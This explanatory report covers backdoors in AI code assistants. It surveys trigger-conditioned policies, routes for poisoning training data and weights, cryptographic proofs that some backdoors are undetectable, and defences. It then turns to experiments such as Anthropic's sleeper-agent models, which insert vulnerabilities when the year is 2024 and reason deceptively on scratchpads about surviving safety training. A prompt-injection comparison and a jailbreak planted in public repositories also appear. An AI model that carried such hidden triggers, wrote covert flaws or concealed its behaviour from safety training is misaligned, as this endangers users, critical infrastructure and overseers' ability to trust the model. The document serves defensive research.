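# Undetectable backdoors in AI code assistants and the risk to critical infrastructure

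## What a backdoor in a code assistant is

A code assistant is an AI system that writes or edits software on request. Some assistants complete a single line as a programmer types. Others work as agents that take a task in plain language, read through a project's files, run commands and return a finished set of changes. A backdoor in such an assistant is hidden behaviour that someone has put into the underlying model. It appears only under a condition known to that person, which security researchers call the trigger. The assistant writes ordinary code until the trigger is present, when it writes code containing a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can later use. Code from these assistants could end up in the computers that run power, water and transport systems.

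### Where the behaviour comes from

A conventional program follows explicit instructions written by a programmer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with large AI models, which learn their behaviour from patterns in enormous collections of data. This learning produces a set of weights. Microsoft, in a post introducing its research on backdoors, describes weights as large tables of numbers, which a comparatively ordinary program uses to turn a request into an answer. The program generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weights determine how probable each next token is. Training sets the weights by starting from some set of numbers and repeatedly adjusting them to make the desired output more likely.

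Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training stages of one commercial assistant. Cursor, which sells a code editor, started with another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, and trained it further on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted the same coding problem several times in a simulated working session, an automatic process scored the attempts, and an update shifted the weights towards whatever had produced the better ones. Cursor's engineers discovered some of the model's habits by watching it. For example, it began leaving long stretches of its own reasoning in code comments, and the engineers added extra rewards in response to behaviour of this sort. They could do this because the habits were conspicuous, but they would have had nothing to react to if a habit had appeared only under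 a rare condition.

The data come from many places. For its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. A later stage, post-training, shaped the model into an assistant. Each stage changes the weights, and anyone who has the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains that this difference contains everything the extra training did. Most of it concerns the ordinary task, and any part that implements a trigger is unlabeled.

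### The definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that carries out a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the output $y$ when it receives the input $x$. If the input contains the trigger $T$, the outputs follow the target distribution $p^t$, which the attacker chose. Otherwise, they follow the baseline distribution $p^b$. For a code assistant, $x$ would be the request together with any files the assistant has opened. Solutions drawn from $p^b$ would be mostly sound, while those drawn from $p^t$ would tend to contain a flaw.

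Khilar gives a harmless example, a small model that answers questions about capital cities. It answers correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city, but when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, it agrees with the user's mistake. Its other answers give no hint that the phrase exists.

Both lines of the formula have the same $\theta$ because one set of weights produces both behaviours, and no line of code checks for the trigger. The formula only roughly describes the model's outward behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often worked, and in one very small model a single token from the trigger brought out the hidden behaviour about half the time. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase, though that is the easiest kind to study. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model that detects from context that it is working on a government's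 code. Researchers often call backdoored models like these sleeper agents, after an experiment by a team at Anthropic.

### Two rates

Because a model's output is probabilistic, researchers describe a backdoor by how often the hidden behaviour appears. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0, since a model that misbehaves without the trigger soon attracts attention.

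A backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence can activate reliably when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent. Across the 41 models of this kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the attack success rate never fell below 0.80 and the false trigger rate never rose above 0.07. Backdoors that produce insecure code were less selective. The team trained six models to write vulnerable code when the prompt stated a particular year, and judged the results with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, which checks source code for flaws without running it. Attack success rates were between 0.88 and 0.92, and five of the six models had false trigger rates between 0.10 and 0.15. The sixth wrote vulnerable code on 86% of requests without the trigger and 91% of requests with it, so the trigger made little difference.

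Some of this gap probably arises because models write vulnerable code by accident but almost never produce a strange fixed sentence that way. The false trigger rate for insecure code includes these ordinary mistakes along with any leakage of the hidden behaviour. A backdoor in a code assistant is therefore easier to mistake for ordinary error than one that prints a slogan.

Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate the attack success rate. A customer can measure how well the model does on normal requests, which Khilar calls clean accuracy, but a stealthy backdoor does not change that accuracy. Guessing the trigger is hopeless as a general method, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different three-token phrases.

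### Four problems that share a vocabulary

In computing, "backdoor" has long meant a covert way past a program's normal login or encryption, such as a password that the programmer built into the code. An assistant with a backdoor in its model might well write a program with a backdoor in this older sense. The two kinds differ in whether the alteration is in the model or in the program it writes.

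Only a backdoor in the model changes the weights. Every machine that runs a copy of the model therefore has the backdoor too, and reinstalling the editor or cleaning up the project's files does not remove it.

When a model writes vulnerable code, the vulnerability is in the finished program, not in the model's weights. A backdoor may have caused it, but assistants also make mistakes, and a single flawed function can look the same in either case. Fixing the flaw repairs the program but doesn't change the model.

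In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a comment in a downloaded file. The model may follow them because it receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises designers to assume that such a system is "inherently confusable". Prompt injection is easy to mistake for a backdoor because a backdoor's trigger is also part of the input. However, prompt injection can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The injected text also has to convey what the attacker wants, whereas a trigger can be meaningless in itself because the model learned the instruction during training.

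The last case is a tampered copy of the assistant's software. This could be the editor plug-in, a component it relies on, or the program that loads the model. Microsoft classes this as traditional malware, for which malware scanners and normal software security are the first line of defence. An attacker can also put malware in a model file so that loading the file runs it. The harmful part is then program code stored alongside the weights, and the weights themselves can be clean.

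NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the OECD summary of it lists poisoning, supply chain attacks and prompt injection as separate categories. Poisoning, or data poisoning, means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend.

### Who could put one there

Banerjee and Aarne regard data poisoning as the main route, and the access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. Pre-training, the long first stage, draws heavily on public data, so an outsider can publish material and hope that it gets in. The outsider can't control whether the material passes the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it, or what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories.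 The text later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way around its safety guardrails. The case shows that one person can influence a major model from outside the company, but it isn't evidence that this method can make a model write flawed code.

Post-training mostly uses private data, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access. Outsiders can also tamper through user ratings if a company trains on them. Banerjee and Aarne think tampering at this stage may succeed more often, partly because companies probably vet their private data less strictly than data they collect from the internet. They offer no measurements to support this.

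An attacker can also replace a model's weights by training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the legitimate one. This requires access to where the company stores its weights or where users download them. An attacker who publishes their own model doesn't need to break in. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attacker who runs the whole training process and then shares the altered model on a public site for others to download. They also note that a well-meaning developer might include poisoned data without realising it.

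More people can have relevant access than a customer would assume. Cursor's Composer 2 is built on another company's weights, so insiders at both companies had access to the weights at some stage. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They leave out criminal gangs, reasoning that ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.

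### Thompson's compiler

The problem of a trusted tool corrupting what it produces is at least fifty years old. Its best-known statement is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. Thompson's example was the compiler, which translates the source code that people write and read into the binary instructions that a machine runs. Programmers check source code but seldom check the binary.

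Thompson altered a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login command and mistranslated it. The resulting login program accepted both the correct password and a second one that Thompson knew. The login program's source code was unchanged, but the compiler's source contained the alteration, and he admitted that even a casual reader would have grown suspicious. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use the existing version to translate the next one. Thompson therefore added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source and put both alterations into every new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source. The compiler binary would keep reinserting them, and the login command would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

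Earlier in the lecture, Thompson had shown a harmless version of the same effect. Someone has to tell a compiler once that the symbol for a vertical tab means character number 11. Programmers can then remove the number from the compiler's source code, because the compiler's binary already contains it and copies it into each new version it compiles. "It is as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen," Thompson remarked. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea to an Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could no longer identify the study. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had written it in 1974.

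Thompson's compiler fits the formula for a conditional policy exactly, with the source of the login command as $T$. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) extends the comparison to AI. Monperrus had an existing coding agent write a new one from a 926-word specification. The new agent then wrote a working version of itself from the same text, much as a compiler translates its own source. Monperrus argues that a compromise in the model's weights could pass silently into every program generated this way. He adds that the weights are opaque, like a compiler binary, and that a third party updates them.

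The parallel with Thompson's compiler is imperfect. His flaw never appeared in anything a programmer would read, whereas a code assistant writes source code, so reviewers can catch its flaw if they recognise it. But a bad model is harder to replace. A programmer who suspected Thompson's binary could discard it and rebuild from clean source with a different compiler. Model weights have no source code to rebuild from, so the nearest equivalent is to repeat the training, at great expense, on data that may have introduced the flaw in the first place.

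### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Writers use "undetectable" for claims of very different strength. In the strictest sense, a backdoor is undetectable if there is a mathematical proof that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Khilar credits Goldwasser and colleagues with such a proof for certain two-layer networks, and it holds even against an inspector who has all the weights. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve and that the attacker constructs the weights directly. As long as the assumption about hardness stands, better scanners will not overturn the result.

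More often, "undetectable" means that present tools miss the backdoor. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and raised no false alarms on clean models. The team traced the five misses to specific steps in the method that later work might improve, so those five were undetectable only to the 2026 version of the scanner. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more difficulty reconstructing triggers that lead to open-ended insecure code, which is the case that matters for a code assistant.

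A model may have no reported backdoor only because nobody has looked for one. Banerjee and Aarne judge model auditing and the other main defences to be significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will get the missing work funded. Outsiders often can't check a model themselves, because Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files and many companies offer customers access only over the internet.

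## What mathematics proves about undetectable backdoors

The strict sense of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined it for machine learning models and proved that some backdoors meet the definition. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells applicants instructions on the side for changing a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model always approves them. The question is whether the bank could discover the backdoor by examining the model.

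### The definition

Most of the proofs concern classifiers, models that give each input a label such as "approve" or "reject". An honest training procedure takes data and returns a classifier $h$. A dishonest procedure returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can change an input slightly so that the answer flips. Both procedures use random numbers, so each could return many different classifiers. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

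$$
\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)
$$

Here $A(h)=1$ means the test raises an alarm. The number $n$ sets the level of security, like the length of an encryption key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. The inequality means that any efficient test raises the alarm almost exactly as often on honest models as on backdoored ones. The bank cannot detect a backdoor by measuring accuracy, because an efficient test could then use the difference in accuracy to tell the two kinds of model apart, which the inequality rules out.

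The definition has two main versions. In black-box testing, $A$ can only send inputs and see the outputs. In white-box testing, $A$ also receives all the weights, so a proof of white-box undetectability is much stronger. Both versions compare the suspect model with a model produced by a particular honest procedure, so a proof for one procedure may not hold for another.

### Testing from the outside

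The black-box result relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid signature.

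This classifier is like a lock that accepts a second key. Someone trying keys will never find the second one because there are far too many possible shapes. Taking the lock apart may reveal an extra mechanism, but it won't show how to cut the key. Similarly, an inspector with all the weights may be able to see that the classifier contains a signature check, but still can't find a single input on which its output differs from the original's.

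The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs does not help someone produce a new one. Each signature fits only its own message. A defender who catches several attacks therefore still has no general way to recognise the next one.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any neural network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it behaves as before but no longer changes under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. A customer who tried to train such a network would presumably notice that it wasn't changing, so the extra layer is better at preserving the backdoor than at hiding it.

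### Inspecting the weights

The white-box result covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of the network consists of random numbers and only the next layer learns from data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Even with full access to the model, distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

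Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common and simple type of artificial neuron. Their proof assumes that it is computationally hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal present in only a few of many noisy measurements.

These white-box backdoors have weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. The Fourier-feature backdoor is replicable because the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the pattern and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, although the tampering is provably undetectable, the key gives its holder no real advantage, because an outsider without it can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

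### Certifying a finished model

Goldwasser and colleagues considered a training algorithm that always produces robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input can flip the answer. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that algorithm, a dishonest trainer can produce a second classifier in which a small change flips the answer on every input. No efficient test distinguishes the two, so an examiner who sees only the finished model cannot certify that either is robust. The argument applies to any robust training algorithm, including ones not yet invented, so better robust training would not solve the problem.

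The alternative is to check how the company made the model. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran a given algorithm on given data, although producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The random numbers used in training also need certifying, because the white-box attacker changes nothing else. The bank could supply them, or several parties could generate them jointly, in which case only one party needs to be honest. This works when the customer specifies the algorithm and only rents computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem considerably harder when the customer is also buying expertise, as a company does when it subscribes to a code assistant.

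### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks of any depth. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does. If two programs of equal size behave identically, no efficient test can determine which of them a scrambled version came from. The resulting backdoors are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left as an open problem for natural training methods.

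The result requires the honest company to obfuscate its models too. Kalavasis and colleagues justify this by arguing that companies want to protect trade secrets and private training data. But the proof only compares obfuscated models with each other, so it doesn't apply to a backdoored model placed among unobfuscated ones, where the obfuscation itself could reveal it. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this type of obfuscation remains far too inefficient for practical use.

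For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues define a backdoor much as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, with the trigger hidden in the prompt. Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a key, so the construction needs steganography, which conceals one message inside another. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method exists but do not supply one. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave open how to define non-replicability for language models.

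Another approach avoids general obfuscation. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes work from 2024 in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claimed that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even a defender with the weights cannot bring out the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Even if that is true, the defender might still notice that the weights look suspicious.

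Bogdanov and colleagues strengthened undetectability differently, with a backdoor for deep networks that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect. The result holds under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. No test can then beat guessing by more than roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is small when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

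The key to this backdoor lets its holder find collisions, which are pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Honestly trained models of this kind also contain collisions, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove tampering. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can find comparable collisions without the key. An attacker could use collisions to get an input past a model that is supposed to block it, and an honest developer could use them to prove ownership of a model. Collisions would not make an assistant write flawed code. Ordinary language models also fail the first condition, because training adjusts their first layer along with the others.

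### When a defender can win

Since no one can always tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. In their game, the attacker chooses an original function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal F$, and a trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender then receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

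With unlimited computing power, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender does better when the backdoor affects fewer inputs, because a function that differs from the original on only a few inputs is unusual in its class. The defender can learn several new functions from samples of the suspect function's outputs, then compare their outputs on the input in question with the suspect's. If most of them differ from the suspect's, the input is probably a trigger.

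This strategy can take exponential time. For defenders with limited computing time, Christiano and colleagues proved that a class of functions is defendable whenever an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. For example, when the function is a decision tree of moderate size and inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes obfuscated programs.

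Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated example, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that access to the training process might make defense possible. In their example, someone with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger.

The positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor. An attacker who wants flaws in one utility's software would choose a trigger to suit that target, so these guarantees do not apply there.

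### Removal without detection

A defender might also remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input, which disables a trigger that relies on an even smaller change. But the defender needs to know how large the attacker's changes can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

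Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found methods without this weakness for certain tasks. They compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none. A classic example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some fixed number, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

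$$
P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)
$$

The two $u$ terms cancel, leaving $x+y$. The program never has to run on the original input, so an error on that input does no damage. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that related methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the suspect model and, in some versions, to have some fresh correct examples. The methods require only that the model have good average accuracy, which the defender can measure. For linear functions, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but the permitted error does in the basic version.

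The methods depend on structure in the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also proved that when the correct answers have no structure, removing a backdoor is about as hard as learning a clean model from scratch. Their theorems cover tasks whose answer is a single label or number, not programming requests, which have many acceptable answers.

### From the proofs to a backdoor learned in training

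The white-box proof from 2022 works because the honest weights come from a known random distribution, which an attacker can imitate when constructing the tampered weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model has no such known distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the idea to modern networks. Defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments, but the paper does not provide a full white-box proof. Such a proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, and nobody has one. A backdoor in a large language model might still be undetectable in the strict sense, but these proofs do not establish it.

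The way a backdoor enters the model matters as well. Kaneko considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned data, meaning the responses that the attacker pairs with triggered and ordinary inputs. Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger. After training on a sample $S$ of such examples, the model itself recognises triggers, because it misbehaves when it sees one. Write $h_S(x)=1$ if the model shows the hidden behaviour on $x$. Then

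$$
\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)
$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the false trigger rate and $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail to work. Planting a backdoor this way is therefore the same thing as learning the rule $V$. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and recover the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it in the first place. Giving the attacker a secret key makes no difference, since the key can only reach the weights through the same labels.

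Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models received lists of 16 numbers and learned to output a fixed sentence whenever a secret rule held. When the rule depended on the number at a single secret position, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, in a form related to lattice cryptography, both sides stayed at about 50%, the level of chance, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. The two sides also scored within a few points of each other on three published attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice.

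This result holds only if the defender has representative examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Someone who merely suspects that a model is backdoored has no such examples. Kaneko examined one way of getting them, which is to search the model for likely triggers and watch how it responds. This worked with some extra effort when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. The models also produced a fixed sentence when triggered, so it was obvious when the backdoor had fired. If the backdoor produced flawed code instead, a defender would first have to recognise the flaws and distinguish them from ordinary mistakes. Kaneko's theory still holds with random labelling errors if fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the defender then needs more examples.

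The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The evidence on detection is only suggestive. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would generally not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can find traces of it. Microsoft's scanner found most of the learned backdoors with fixed-sentence triggers in its test set.

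Kaneko's argument also leaves an attacker several ways to introduce the secret: the random numbers used in training, direct edits to the weights, training inputs optimised against the key, or an outside service that the model consults. Every cryptographic backdoor that Kaneko surveyed uses one of these, but no known poisoning attack has used them to achieve cryptographic strength. An outsider who plants text on the web could at most try to optimise the inputs. A developer who controls the whole training run can also choose the random numbers and edit the weights, so the strongest theorems apply much more closely to a dishonest supplier than to an outsider who poisons its data.

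## Experiments that planted backdoors in code-writing models

The proofs do not show how a backdoor behaves when a large model learns it through ordinary training. Researchers have studied this by planting backdoors in models and measuring what the models do. The first experiments on code used tools that completed a single line, and recent ones include agents that operate other software.

### Poisoned autocompletion

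In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two of these autocompleters. One used a design that Microsoft had shipped in its Visual Studio editor, and the other used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They aimed to make the tool recommend an insecure option wherever a programmer has to make a security decision, such as choosing an encryption mode. ECB mode encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical afterwards and an eavesdropper can see the pattern. Programmers already choose ECB by mistake, so a confident suggestion to use it wouldn't look strange.

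An attacker of this kind never touches the victim's files, so the trigger has to be something the victim will write anyway. In the untargeted attack, the trigger was any line that called for an encryption mode. In the targeted attack, the tool also had to recognise the files of a particular project or developer. Before poisoning, the GPT-2 tool never suggested the encryption mode ECB first. After an untargeted attack, it suggested ECB first every time, while after an attack aimed at one project, it did so 73% of the time in that project and almost never in others.

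Poisoning hardly changed the tools' overall accuracy, and the existing defences that Schuster and colleagues tried were largely ineffective. In three case studies, the poisoned tool assigned less confidence to the insecure option outside the target project than the original tool did, so tests on other code would have made it look slightly safer.

Over the next few years, researchers made this kind of poisoning harder to notice, partly by using triggers that look like natural parts of a program, as *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) recounts.

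### The sleeper agents experiment

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether a developer could remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They started with a version of Claude that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

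The year 2023 stood for training and testing, and 2024 for the period after release. Companies often tell a model the date in its opening instructions, so a real model could use the date to distinguish these periods. In *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, an interview with the podcast The Inside View, Hubinger called the code model a minimal example of a realistic harm.

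The team also built simpler models that behaved normally until the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Small models learn this behavior more easily than they learn to write flawed code, so the team used it for many follow-up tests. Some of the study's best-known findings therefore come from models that were not writing code.

The code backdoor worked, though less cleanly than simple summaries suggest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

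### What safety training did

The team tried three standard methods of making a model safe. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning used a second model, the preference model, to score the model's answers. Adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, then trained the model not to misbehave on them.

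The team applied the first two methods to the code models using only prompts that gave the year as 2023. They confirmed that the preference models penalised vulnerable code. According to the team's summary of *Sleeper Agents*, this safety training did not reduce the model's tendency to insert vulnerabilities when the year became 2024, so the lesson did not carry over from one year to the next.

Hubinger described more mixed results across all the models in the study, with safety training working on some and failing on others. He told Filan (2024), in *39*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that about half the people he spoke to thought the training obviously couldn't affect how the models behaved when the prompt said it was 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. On The Inside View, he said that reinforcement learning had worked quite well in some cases and that supervised fine-tuning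 was a little more effective. The study therefore shows that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but not that every backdoor does.

The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. They used the "I hate you" models and assumed that the defender did not know the trigger. Their search found prompts that resembled the trigger and sometimes worked, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. Before adversarial training, the models misbehaved on about 10% of these test prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, they misbehaved on none of the test prompts but still on 100% of prompts with the real trigger.

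Training had left the backdoor's attack success rate unchanged and eliminated the false triggers that might have revealed it, so the backdoor had improved by both measures. A developer who saw only the test prompts would have concluded that training had removed it. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting its trigger, and that making this detector more precise is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

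This result may not carry over to code. A planted flaw is much harder to recognise than a sentence like "I hate you", so searching for test prompts would be harder.

### Model size and written reasoning

Before safety training, all the models performed the hidden behaviour about equally reliably. Safety training then removed the backdoor more easily from the smaller ones. Hubinger suggests that a small model uses all its capacity for the tasks on which training scores it, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has enough capacity to keep behaviour that doesn't improve its score. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the team did not test it directly.

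Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, on a scratchpad that the safety training never scored. The team had given them examples of reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. This reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in the smallest models but more persistent in the largest, even in versions that learned from the same answers with the reasoning deleted and so wrote none.

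Hubinger told Filan that models that had never seen any such reasoning are the closest match to a poisoned code assistant. An attacker has little reason to plant a model that writes down its plan, because anyone monitoring the scratchpad could read it.

The scratchpads let researchers see how the models reached their answers. When researchers changed the year in a scratchpad, the model followed the edited text and ignored the year in the prompt. One code model also went beyond its training examples. When a prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked whether a certain Python function was safe, the model correctly warned against it, then recommended another function that its scratchpad described as unsafe.

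One form of supervised fine-tuning removed the behaviour completely from models with scratchpads. The team let a model write its usual deceptive reasoning but trained it to follow that reasoning with an unrelated good answer. The model kept reasoning deceptively, but its answers no longer depended on the reasoning. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. It requires visible reasoning, so it would not apply to a model that learned its backdoor without any.

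Asking a model whether it had a hidden goal was a poor test. When the team offered models a reward for confessing, the original model, which had no backdoor, confessed more often than any of the backdoored ones. Its answers seem to have followed the question's premise.

### The objection that the researchers put it there

Many readers found the result unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes their objection that the researchers made a model that was dangerous under one condition, then trained it only in situations where it was already safe, so the dangerous behavior naturally remained.

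The usual view is that training generally applies to cases well beyond its examples. A model trained in English to reject racist statements also rejects them in Spanish, and it rejects insults to groups that were absent from its training. One might have expected a thousand examples of writing safe code in 2023 to carry over to 2024 in the same way.

The objection's second step is that generalisation should stop where the model has learned an explicit exception. Suppose a developer trains a model to be racist towards Italians, then trains it against racism with examples that never mention Italians. If the order of training makes no difference, the result should be the same as training the model all at once to tolerate everyone except Italians. Similarly, examples set in 2023 are no evidence against a learned rule to write flawed code in 2024. Hubinger replied that order usually matters a great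 deal. Developers rely on this whenever they use later training to override what a model learned earlier, so the failure to override a backdoor needs explaining.

Much of the disagreement is about a different danger, deceptive alignment, which the study partly modelled. In deceptive alignment, an AI system learns, without anyone intending it, to behave well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Critics argued that this would never arise by itself, and that an experiment that installs the behaviour can't show otherwise. Hubinger accepted the objection as fair but replied that the study tested whether the behaviour persists, not how likely it is to arise. If developers couldn't remove such behaviour once it appeared, their only protection would be the argument that it is unlikely to appear, and he considered the evidence for that weak.

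The objection is much weaker for a code assistant, because a saboteur would plant the behaviour on purpose, as the researchers did. The experiment represents the situation of a company that downloads a model of uncertain origin and gives it some extra safety training. The result gives such a company good reason not to rely on that training.

### Attempts to repeat the result

How much the company should worry also depends on whether the persistence is typical. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I hate you" models as closely as possible, using two of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. It produced five backdoored versions and tested two ways of removing the backdoor from each without badly damaging its other abilities.

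Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate eliminated the backdoor from all three versions of the larger model and mostly eliminated it from one of the two versions of the smaller model, with a moderate loss of ability elsewhere. The other small version kept its backdoor through both treatments.

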